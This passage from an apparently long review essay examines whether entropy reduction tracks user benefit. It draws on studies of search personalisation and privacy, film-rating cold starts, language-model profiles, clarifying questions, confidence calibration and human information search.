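That figure is less reliable than it looks because the 14 attributes can combine in more than 100,000 ways, but the logs contain at most 271 searches per distinct query on average. Many combinations therefore match only a few searches, which may lead to the same site by chance and make entropy look too low. Krause and Horvitz smoothed their probability estimates to reduce this problem. They also used an attribute for whether the person had visited the same website before. As they describe it, this attribute seems to depend on the page the person then clicked, which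 a search engine could not know in advance.

### Turning bits into benefit

A designer cannot tell from a figure of 1.92 bits how much better the search would be for the user, or whether the improvement is worth the loss of privacy. Krause and Horvitz therefore ran a survey inside Microsoft, which received 1,451 responses, and used it to put utility and privacy on the same scale:

1. Respondents rated how sensitive they were about sharing their location at different levels of detail, such as their region, city or zip code.
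2. They said how much a search engine would have to improve before they would share information of a given sensitivity. The options included improvements of 25%, 50% and 100%, and a refusal to share at any level of improvement.
3. Krause and Horvitz converted an improvement by a factor of x into log₂ x bits. A 25% improvement became 0.32 bits, and a doubling of search performance became 1 bit.
4. They calculated from the logs how much each level of location detail helps to identify someone, and fitted this to the median number of bits that respondents required.

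The resulting conversion factor was about 5.12, so an attribute that raises the chance of identifying a searcher by ten percentage points is worth sharing only if it reduces entropy by at least about half a bit. The optimisation then selected seven attributes, which together reduced entropy by about 1.4 bits. It left out occupation, the most informative single attribute, because respondents considered it sensitive and the other attributes already provided much of the same information.

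The survey measured how much improvement people said they would require, but the conversion from improvement to bits is an assumption. No respondent tried a search engine with 1 bit less uncertainty, and Krause and Horvitz did not test whether searches became twice as fast when entropy fell by 1 bit. If the conversion is right, the seven attributes should make search about 2.6 times as good (2^1.4). The survey respondents were also not the people whose searches were in the logs.

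The assumption is reasonable if a searcher reads down a long list of equally likely pages. Cutting the list from 1,024 pages to 512 nearly halves the average number of pages they must read, from 512.5 to 256.5. But cutting it from two pages to one also removes 1 bit, and lowers the average only from 1.5 pages to 1. The conversion can also underestimate the benefit. Suppose the page listed first is right 90% of the time, and otherwise the right page is equally likely to be any of the next hundred. The searcher reads 6.05 pages on average. Context that identifies the right page removes 1.13 bits and makes the search six times as fast, while the conversion predicts a little over twice as fast.

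An error of this size could change which attributes a designer collects. The table compares the selected attributes with two simpler sets. The balance is the entropy reduction minus the privacy cost. The last column shows the balance if doubling search performance takes 2 bits, which doubles the privacy cost in bits.

| Attributes | Entropy reduction (bits) | Privacy cost (bits) | Balance | Balance if doubling takes 2 bits |
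|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seven selected | 1.4 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Four search statistics | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Demographic details | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 | −0.35 |

With the original conversion, the seven selected attributes are clearly the best of these sets. If each bit of entropy reduction brings less benefit than assumed, the four search statistics (such as whether the person searches every day) do better, and collecting demographic details is worse than collecting nothing. The exact conversion doesn't affect the broader finding that a few attributes can provide most of the available entropy reduction with little loss of privacy. But it is still unknown whether searchers would notice the improvement.

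### A different measure for privacy

For privacy, where they reject entropy, Krause and Horvitz imagine an adversary who sees the shared attributes and makes one guess at the searcher's identity. The privacy loss is the adversary's expected chance of being right:

Σ P(a) max P(y | a),

where a is a possible set of attribute values and y a possible identity. To this they add a cost for how sensitive people consider each attribute.

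Suppose 16 people are equally likely to have made a search, and four yes-or-no attributes together identify the right one. Each attribute removes 1 bit of uncertainty, but the adversary's chance of guessing correctly rises from 1/16 to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and then 1. The last attribute adds 50 percentage points, eight times as much as the first. In the search logs, a full list of someone's topic interests often identified them uniquely, so sharing the whole list had a balance of −1.73.

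Krause and Horvitz use two uncertainty measures for the same attributes because the searcher and the adversary face different decisions. A searcher can look through several results, while the adversary has only one guess, like an assistant that gives a single answer.

### Which searches benefit from personal context

Krause and Horvitz cite earlier work that found click entropy useful. *A Large-scale Evaluation and Analysis of Personalized Search Strategies* (Dou, Song and Wen, 2007) defines it as the entropy of the pages that people click after making the same query. If everyone who searches for "Google" clicks the company's homepage, the click entropy is zero.

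Dou and colleagues studied 12 days of MSN search logs from 10,000 users. They used the first 11 days to learn about each person, then re-ordered the results of searches from the last day and checked whether the pages people had clicked moved up. A clicked page in first place scored full credit, and the credit halved with every four places down. Two of their methods used past clicks, either the person's own or those of people with similar interests. Three others built a profile of the topics the person read about.

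Personalisation helped most on queries where people's clicks varied most. For queries with a click entropy of at least 2.5 bits, both click-based methods improved the score by more than 23%. For queries below 0.5 bits, the better of the two improved it by only 0.37%, which was not statistically significant.

The topic profiles made results worse for queries with less than 1.5 bits, and on average over all queries. Dou and colleagues give the example of a sports fan who searches for "office" wanting help with Microsoft's software. A system that relies on the fan's interests may move irrelevant sports pages to the top. The researchers attribute the poor results partly to their simple implementation, which used all of a person's past searches, including those unrelated to the current one.

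This evidence supports using entropy to decide which queries to personalise, but it doesn't show that entropy can be used to choose the right context. Click entropy measures how much people's choices vary before the system knows anything about the individual. Krause and Horvitz measure how far each attribute reduces that variation. A query's results may be open to much improvement even when the attribute that reduces entropy most does little for the ranking. Dou and colleagues did not measure how much entropy each of their methods removed.

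Click entropy can overstate even the room for improvement. When clicks on a query are spread evenly over four pages, the click entropy is 2 bits, whether every searcher reads all four pages or four equal groups each want a different one. Personalisation can do little in the first case, since everyone wants the same pages, but it can help a great deal in the second.

Many of the gains in this study also came from people returning to pages they already knew. Using a person's own past clicks raised the average score from 45.7 to 59.5 for queries that the person had made before and that left room for improvement, but changed nothing for queries that were new to the person.

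### What people click and what they want

People can only click on what a search engine shows them, and they are more likely to notice results near the top. Hu, Zhang and colleagues call this position bias a well-known problem in *Characterizing Search Intent Diversity into Click Models*. It can make click entropy low even when users want different results. Suppose 90% of people who search for a risotto recipe click the first result and 10% click the second, which gives a click entropy of 0.47 bits. If the search engine swapped the two results and 90% still clicked whichever came first, the entropy would be the same, and the clicks would mainly reflect the order of the list.

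Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the original ranking may have influenced the clicks they used to test their methods. The methods got no credit for moving up a page that a person would have liked but never noticed. Tests on replayed logs may therefore underestimate a new ranking that moves up good pages from further down the list.

Asking people to judge results in random order avoids this problem. Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2009) did this for 699 queries in *Potential for Personalization*. For each query, participants rated at least 40 results by whether they personally found them relevant. Their ratings differed greatly, even when they seemed to want nearly the same thing, such as "key papers" and "important papers" on human-computer interaction.

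Teevan and colleagues compared these ratings with logs of about 2.4 million queries and with the contents of people's computers. Measures based on behaviour, such as past visits to a page, seemed better at capturing whether a result was relevant, while measures of how closely a result resembled material the person had already read seemed better at capturing differences between people. A designer may therefore learn less from clicks about how much individuals differ than click entropy suggests. In *To Personalize or Not to Personalize*, Teevan, Dumais and Liebling (2008) found that variation in behaviour correlates with variation in people's ratings, but that the quality of the results and the searcher's task also affect how much behaviour varies.

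Clicks also don't show whether the user regretted the visit. Someone may click a sensational headline, read for ten minutes and wish they had not. A system that predicted the click would have lower entropy and log loss, and the visit would count as a success under the 30-second rule.

### Choosing films for new users to rate

When someone joins a film recommendation site, the site has no information about their taste, so it must choose which films to ask them to rate. Rashid, Albert and colleagues (2002), in *Getting to Know You*, compared ways of choosing these films on MovieLens, a site run by their research group.

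One method ranked films by the entropy of their existing ratings. If nearly everyone gives a film four stars, a new user's rating of it is easy to predict and reveals little. If opinions are divided, the rating should reveal more about the user's taste. But obscure films can also have high entropy, and hardly any new users will have seen them. A film with only five ratings, one at each level from one star to five, has the maximum entropy of 2.32 bits.

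The researchers therefore also tried multiplying a film's entropy by its popularity, which approximates the expected number of bits gained by showing it. Suppose 1% of users have seen a film with an entropy of 2 bits, and 40% have seen one with 1.5 bits. Showing the first yields 0.02 bits on average, and showing the second yields 0.6 bits.

Rashid and colleagues first tested the methods on old ratings from 7,335 users who had each rated at least 200 films. They hid each user's ratings, simulated showing the user between 30 and 90 films, and revealed any ratings the user had given those films. They used the revealed ratings to predict the user's other ratings. Users had rated the fewest films when the films were chosen by entropy alone, and the predictions were also least accurate. The product of popularity and entropy gave the most accurate predictions for a given number of films, with popularity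 alone close behind.

Collecting more ratings did not always help. Another method selected films similar to those the person had already rated, and it found by far the most films that people had seen. Yet its predictions from 57 ratings were only about as accurate as those from eight ratings of randomly chosen films. The researchers suggest that *Star Trek* fans may have had to rate one *Star Trek* film after another, although their first rating could have predicted most of the others.

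Both failures come from using the entropy of the answer in place of information gain. The entropy of a film's ratings doesn't reflect whether the user has seen it, whether the system could already predict this person's rating, or how much the rating would reveal about other films. *Active Collaborative Filtering* criticises this work for relying on simple rules without a utility function, and proposes using the expected value of information. Uncertainty can also be measured in other ways. On data from a Dutch department store's website, *Addressing the Cold User Problem* found that the best method overall combined popularity with Gini impurity, which is the Brier score's uncertainty measure.

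Rashid and colleagues then ran a live trial with 351 people who joined MovieLens over ten days. The site showed each person ten films per page until they had rated at least ten. The researchers had already ruled out entropy alone, because two people in a pilot study each had to look through several hundred films before finding ten to rate. They also replaced popularity with its logarithm in the combined method, because the method otherwise chose almost the same films as popularity alone. The averages in the table cover only people who finished signing up.

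| How the site chose films | People | Gave up | Average pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 91 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Similarity to films already rated | 92 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Log of popularity × entropy | 92 | 13 | 4.0 |
| The site's existing method | 76 | 16 | 7.0 |

Giving entropy more influence roughly doubled the number of pages compared with popularity alone. The live trial did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether the extra effort led to better recommendations. The replayed data can't show this either, because the version that performed best on them was not tested in the trial. Users of the existing method had declined the experimental ones, so they may have differed from the other users.

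The researchers assumed that satisfaction would rise as effort fell, but did not measure it. The ratings describe only films people had chosen to watch. The average rating on MovieLens was close to four out of five, and Rashid and colleagues think people are more likely to have seen films they like. They also warn that popular films get more recommendations and therefore more ratings, while a film the site rarely shows has little chance of earning good ratings, even if people would enjoy it.

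### Personal profiles for language models

A language model can use a person's records directly, as part of its prompt. To suggest a headline for a journalist's new article, for example, a system can include some of their earlier articles and headlines. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask how many of these records the model needs. Their method, ENOUGH, judges a set of records by how probable it makes the person's actual output, not by how much it lowers the model's entropy.

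Write ℓ(S) for the average log-probability per token of this reference output when the prompt contains the profile S, and ℓ(∅) for the same average without a profile. The profile's gain is

ℓ(S) − ℓ(∅).

This is a reduction in log loss, like Kim's score for retrieved passages, but it is measured on what the person wrote instead of on a correct answer.

A positive gain may still have little to do with the individual. Suppose adding one of the journalist's old headlines raises the average log-probability by 0.05, while adding another writer's headline on a similar subject raises it by 0.04. Most of the benefit comes from showing the model any example headline, and only 0.01 is personal. Liu and colleagues make this comparison for each record, using other people's records that match it in subject, length and relevance to the request. They add a bonus for the personal part, provided the whole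 profile helps, and subtract a penalty for the profile's length.

A new request has no reference output yet, so Liu and colleagues score profiles on past requests and train a small model to predict these scores. For a new request, this model adds one record at a time to the profile and stops when it predicts that no further record is worth adding.

They tested ENOUGH on six tasks from LaMP, a benchmark that includes tagging films, predicting product ratings and writing headlines. They built the profiles from earlier records and tested on later ones. ENOUGH did better than all eight existing methods on every task, with both Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The improvements were modest. With Qwen3.5-9B, for example, its accuracy at tagging films was 53.9%, compared with 52.1% for the best existing method. ENOUGH used 44% fewer tokens for the profile than PURPLE, the strongest existing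 method overall. They call the improvements statistically significant, but the paper gives the number of runs as ten in one place and three in another.

Liu and colleagues also tested profiles of a fixed length, made up of the most relevant records. The quality index combines the six tasks, and the last column shows how often the profile made the output worse than using no profile:

| Records in the profile | Quality index | Extra tokens | Made the output worse |
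|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.2 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 97.6 | 200 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 98.5 | 560 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 98.7 | 918 | 23.2% |
| 10 | 97.9 | 1,755 | 31.7% |

Average quality fell when profiles grew from five records to ten, much as extra answers eventually worsened the survey predictions described earlier. The share of people's requests that a profile harmed kept rising as records were added. Quality also fell when the researchers added a relevant record in which the person had acted differently, and the share of harmed outputs rose from 13.1% to 19.0%.

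The subtraction matters because other people's records can also produce a gain. The person's own profile had a gain of 0.041, which makes each token of the reference output about 4% more probable on average. The gain was still 0.024 when the researchers replaced a record with a matched one from someone else, but only 0.005 when they used another person's entire profile. They caution that these results describe how the language model responds to different records, and don't show that a user's identity caused the improvement.

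The reference output records what someone did, which may not be what they would have liked best. If a journalist usually writes dull headlines, a system that learns to reproduce them will score well, even if the journalist wants help writing livelier ones. The record also omits any headline the journalist was never offered.

Liu and colleagues asked people to compare outputs from ENOUGH and PURPLE on 200 headlines and 200 rewritten tweets, without telling them which method had produced which. The judges preferred ENOUGH in 58.7% of comparisons on both tasks, and PURPLE in about 18%. Agreement between judges was only moderate. The judges had read the user's history but were not the users, so they could judge whether a headline sounded like the journalist, but not whether the journalist would have liked it.

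## Experiments with people: satisfaction, reliance and what people choose to find out

Records of clicks and ratings cover only the responses that people happened to get. In an experiment, researchers decide who gets which response and ask people what they thought of it. They can also insert a mistake and see who notices it, which lets them compare how good a response seemed with how good it was.

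### Clarifying questions and satisfaction

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how clarifying questions affect the people who answer them. They recruited 180 people online and gave each person three of six everyday decisions, such as renting an apartment, buying earbuds for cycling or installing a smart lock. Half used an assistant that asked two questions before responding, and the other half got a response immediately.

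Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the instructions left open. The smart lock, for example, had to be installed within a week, but participants could prefer to install it themselves or pay someone to do it. The assistant asked about two of the three preferences and followed the answers. For the third, it picked one of the two options at random.

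The researchers prepared the responses in advance and showed each person one that met every requirement and two that each broke exactly one. For example, a faulty response might respect a person's wish to fit the lock themselves but mention that the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so a careful reader could spot the problem. Participants then marked the parts they wanted to change, or said they would use the response as it was.

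| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant understood" my needs (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

All these differences were statistically significant, though the difference in satisfaction only barely was (p = 0.043). Neither trust in the assistant nor ratings of how useful each response was differed significantly. Most participants did not find the questions a burden.

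Some of the extra satisfaction with the assistant that asked questions was justified. A random choice between two options suits a person half the time, so responses without questions matched 1.5 of the three preferences on average, while responses after two questions matched 2.5. Requests to change something for reasons of taste fell from 19% of responses to 11%. But responses broke requirements equally often in both groups, and the questions made people more willing to use plans that would fail. A designer who compared the assistants only by satisfaction, which is a measure of experienced utility, would see the improvement but miss both of these problems.

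Acceptance rose by about as much for correct responses (15 percentage points) as for faulty ones (13 points). The questions therefore seem to have made people more willing to accept any response, rather than worse at telling good ones from bad. Whether this helps them depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes. If 5 responses in 100 were faulty and people behaved as they did in the experiment, the questions would lead them to accept about 14 more correct responses and, on average, less than one additional faulty one. If two thirds were faulty, as in the experiment, they would accept about 5 more correct responses and 9 more faulty ones.

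### What people stopped checking

Each person who answered questions saw two faulty responses, one with a mistake in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about and one with a mistake in the part it hadn't. They accepted 60% of the first kind and 43% of the second, which is close to the 39% for people who got no questions. When asking for changes, people who had answered questions also named the mistake less often if it was in a part they had discussed (23% of responses, compared with 37%).

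Zheng and colleagues did not measure entropy, but we can calculate from their design how much the questions could have removed. If both options for each preference were equally likely, the assistant started with 3 bits of uncertainty about the user's preferences, and two answers removed 2 bits. None of this uncertainty concerned the deadline for installing the lock, which the user had already stated. Users were then most likely to miss the assistant's mistakes in the parts of the decision where it had learned most about their preferences.

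One explanation Zheng and colleagues offer is grounding, which is how people in a conversation establish that they have understood each other. Once someone has answered a question about installation and seen the answer reflected in the response, the matter may feel settled. This fits the finding that people who answered questions felt they had fewer requirements to keep track of, although they didn't trust the assistant more in general.

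Another explanation is personalisation. People may skim a paragraph that follows their own choice because it looks well considered, while one based on a random choice may stand out. The experiment can't separate this from grounding, because the assistant always asked a question and then used the answer. Researchers could separate them by testing an assistant that already knows people's preferences and follows them without asking.

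Zheng and colleagues also consider familiarity, since people who have just thought about how to install a lock may read about it faster. This could explain the shorter reviewing time, but it doesn't by itself explain why they accepted more mistakes.

Participants kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the specific problem. The questions may therefore have affected what people did about mistakes as well as whether they saw them. Participants reported noticing a smaller share of the mistakes after questions (40% compared with 50%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

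Participants didn't have to live in the apartment or pay for the lock, so they may have checked less carefully than they would in real life. However, the planted mistakes were probably easier to catch than many real ones. In a pilot study with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement, but only one spotted a statement that contradicted its source.

### Confidence and accuracy

Users usually can't see a model's probabilities, so they have to judge its certainty from the text, which can be a poor guide. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared 301 participants' judgments with the models' own probabilities. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o answered multiple-choice or trivia questions and explained their answers. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its answer being right. Participants saw only the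 question, the answer and the explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' normal explanations reached 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got 50% to 63% right. Some of the overestimate may therefore come from participants expecting an ordinary mix of questions.

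In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how they began ("I am not sure," "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"). People's confidence rose as the opening phrase expressed more certainty. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations, compared with 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase about certainty. If extra context leads a model to write more, users may become more confident even when the answer is no better.

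Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may be partly responsible. If people prefer long, detailed explanations, models learn to write them, whether or not the answers deserve that much confidence. User ratings, which can be used to measure the problem, would then also contribute to it.

The researchers next simulated an assistant whose wording matched its confidence, by keeping only the judgements where this happened to be true. People's confidence then followed the models' accuracy more closely, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so when they recognised a doubtful answer they had nothing better to replace it with. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's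 answer would have been right 39% of the time.

This result fits the earlier theory, in which information has value only if it can change what someone does. The same warning could be useful to a person who can look up the answer, ask an expert or put off the decision, which participants in the experiment couldn't do.

The models in this experiment are now old, but newer work still finds that models' confidence is an imperfect guide to their mistakes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model gets 25% of its answers wrong. Withholding the least certain answers until the error rate fell to 5% would also withhold more than half of the correct ones. Showing users the model's confidence would therefore help them, but many wrong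 answers would still be shown with high confidence.

A direct test of the surrogate claim would need to measure both predictive entropy and users' own ratings of benefit for the same responses. Neither of these experiments did so. Steyvers and colleagues came closer, since they recorded a model's probabilities and people's judgements of the same answers, but they asked people how likely an answer was to be right, not how much it helped them. Zheng and colleagues asked about satisfaction but used prepared responses, with no record of a model's probabilities.

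### What people choose to find out

If people naturally look for whatever reduces entropy most, a system that does the same at least chooses questions by the same standard. *Experience matters* (Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people do this by having students sort simulated plankton into two species. The specimens differed only in the form of two features, such as the eye and the claw. The students first learned how these features related to the species by classifying hundreds of specimens, with feedback after each one. The researchers then hid the features and let the students choose only one to look at before classifying each specimen.

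The researchers chose the probabilities so that different rules for choosing a feature would lead to different choices. In one condition, 700 of every 1,000 specimens belong to species A and 300 to species B. A rare form of the eye occurs in 72 of the Bs and none of the As. One form of the claw occurs in 399 of the As and none of the Bs.

Someone who sees neither feature should always guess A and will be right 70% of the time. Seeing the eye lets them identify 72 Bs, which raises their accuracy to 77.2%. Seeing the claw makes them certain about 399 As, but the other 601 specimens are 301 As and 300 Bs, so A is still the best guess and accuracy stays at 70%. Yet the claw has about twice the information gain, 0.28 bits compared with 0.13. The dinner assistant had the same choice between asking about spicy food and asking about lunch.

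In this condition, 23 of 28 students mostly looked at the eye, the feature that improved their accuracy. The table gives the results for all four conditions, including a version in which the researchers stated the probabilities in words and numbers:

| Rules that disagreed | Chose the feature better for accuracy, after practice | Same, when told the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against information gain | 82% | 27% |
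| Accuracy against information gain (other probabilities) | 82% | 30% |
| Accuracy and information gain against total change in probabilities | 96% | 65% |
| Accuracy and information gain against the chance of certainty | 97% | 58% |

Only the first two rows compare accuracy with entropy reduction. After practice, people clearly favoured accuracy. When the researchers told them the probabilities instead, about 70% favoured the feature with the higher information gain. Many of the students took both versions, and their choices in one did not predict their choices in the other.

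In a further experiment, each feature raised accuracy from 50% to 75%, but one had a higher information gain (0.31 bits compared with 0.19) and could sometimes identify the answer with certainty. Only 12 of 22 students preferred it, which suggests that the extra reduction in entropy had little or no appeal even when it required no loss of accuracy.

The practice may have contributed to this result. The typical student classified between 690 and 1,082 specimens, depending on the condition, and was told only whether each answer was right. People rarely have that much experience with a decision they bring to an assistant.

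### When some correct answers are worth more

Meder and Nelson (2012), in *Information search with situation-specific reward functions*, tested whether people would still seek accuracy when doing so paid less. In one of their environments, 44% of specimens belong to species X and 56% to species Y, and correctly classifying an X pays twice as much as correctly classifying a Y. Looking at the eye raises the best possible accuracy from 56% to 64%, while looking at the claw barely changes it. But with the payment for a correct Y counted as 1 unit, looking at the eye raises the best expected payment only from 0.880 to 0.885, while looking at the claw raises it to 1.003.

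People who had practised with feedback about the true species kept preferring the eye, even when the claw paid better. In a second experiment, the unequal payments also applied during practice, and people then chose the better-paying feature. When every correct answer later paid the same, they still preferred that feature, although it was now worse for both accuracy and payment. People seem to have carried over a habit from practice instead of working out what would help them now. When the researchers gave the probabilities in words and numbers, neither accuracy nor payment consistently predicted what people chose.

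Minimising entropy would have selected the better-paying feature in only one of Meder and Nelson's two environments. With the payments above, the claw pays better and also has the higher information gain (0.11 bits compared with 0.05 for the eye). In the second environment, where a correct X pays ten times as much as a correct Y, the claw again pays better, but the eye has the higher information gain (0.32 bits compared with 0.22).

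These results also limit what a designer can learn by watching which information people choose. A user who keeps asking about something may be mistakenly following a habit from an earlier task, and a system that copies the user's choices would repeat that mistake.

### Were people reducing a different entropy?

Meder, Crupi and Nelson (2022), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, later reinterpreted the plankton results. They point out that seeking accuracy is a way of reducing uncertainty, if uncertainty is measured as one minus the highest probability (the entropy for zero-one loss). On this view, the students were reducing an entropy that suited their task, in which they made one guess and all mistakes were equally bad.

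*Generalized Information Theory and Human Cognition* tests a large family of entropies against the same kind of data. A central setting is the power r to which the formula raises each probability before summing. With r = 0, every possible option counts equally, and as r grows, unlikely options count less. For a 90/10 forecast and r = 4, the two terms are 0.656 and 0.0001, so the less likely option has almost no influence. Shannon entropy is the case where r approaches 1.

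In eight situations that people had learned through practice, the best-fitting entropies had a high r, often 4 or more. In 13 situations described in words and numbers, a wide range of entropies, including Shannon's, matched the most common choices. But individual answers in those studies were very noisy.

Meder and colleagues report that the share of people who choose the feature that is better for accuracy ranges from about 20% to 90%, depending on how researchers present the probabilities. The experiments show that people's idea of useful information depends on how they learned about the situation, not that people always prefer accuracy to entropy reduction. A designer therefore can't assume that this idea matches Shannon entropy.

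People may also prefer not to know something. Meder and colleagues mention prospective parents who don't want to learn their child's sex and people who don't want to know whether they have a genetic risk of disease. Such an answer can lower experienced utility even though its information gain can't be negative. An assistant that chose questions only to reduce entropy would not take this preference into account.

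### Scoring the reader's forecasts

An alternative to minimising a model's entropy is to score readers' beliefs after they read its response. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) train a model to write text that helps people make good probability forecasts. They call a model linguistically calibrated if a reader who relies on its text makes calibrated forecasts about related questions.

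Suppose a patient has either condition A or condition B, and 60% of similar cases are A. If a model's note confidently names A, the doctor reading it might give A a probability of 95%. The expected log loss of that forecast is 0.6 × 0.074 + 0.4 × 4.322 = 1.77 bits. If the note instead gives A a probability of 60% and the doctor believes it, the expected loss is 0.97 bits. The doctor's forecast is better in the second case because the note reports the model's uncertainty, even though the model has no more information about the patient.

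This can change the treatment. Suppose A is actually 60% likely, treating the wrong condition has a loss of 10, and a further test that settles the diagnosis has a loss of 2. A doctor who believes A is 95% likely expects a loss of 0.5 from treating it immediately, so they skip the test. Their actual expected loss is 4. A doctor who believes A is 60% likely orders the test and loses 2.

Band and colleagues train the model in these steps:

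1. They take a question with a known answer and turn it into a broader request, such as "Write a paragraph about" the subject.
2. The model writes many paragraphs. Another model summarises them in one paragraph, stating how confident to be in each claim based on how often it appeared.
3. They train the first model to write summaries like this directly.
4. The model writes a new paragraph, and a reader uses it to forecast the answer to the original question.
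5. Reinforcement learning rewards the model with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer.

The second step uses the variation among a model's answers, as semantic entropy does, but passes it on to the reader instead of trying to reduce it. The reward in the last step is the negative log loss of the reader's forecast. A confident mistake therefore lowers the reward, whereas it would count as a success if the objective were to minimise the model's entropy. However, training needs questions with known answers.

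They applied this method to Llama 2 7B. Both people and language models made better-calibrated forecasts after reading its text than after reading text from models trained for factual accuracy. Accuracy was about the same. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to writing biographies, which the model had not been trained on. The main benefit is therefore that readers know better how far to trust an answer, as in the doctor's case.

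Calibration alone is not enough, because a calibrated model can be as uninformative as the dinner assistant that gives every dish 25%. If 75% of a model's claims are true, it could label every claim "75% likely", and readers couldn't tell which to check. If it instead split the claims into two equal groups, one 95% true and the other 55% true, and labeled each group accordingly, the reader's expected log loss would fall from 0.81 to 0.64 bits. Band and colleagues' reward encourages such distinctions because it uses log loss rather than calibration alone.

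Whether a model is linguistically calibrated depends on the reader as well as the text. A phrase such as "fairly sure" may mean 70% to one person and 90% to another, so a model calibrated for one can mislead the other. The reward doesn't account for how serious a particular mistake would be for the reader, or whether they like reading text with many percentages.
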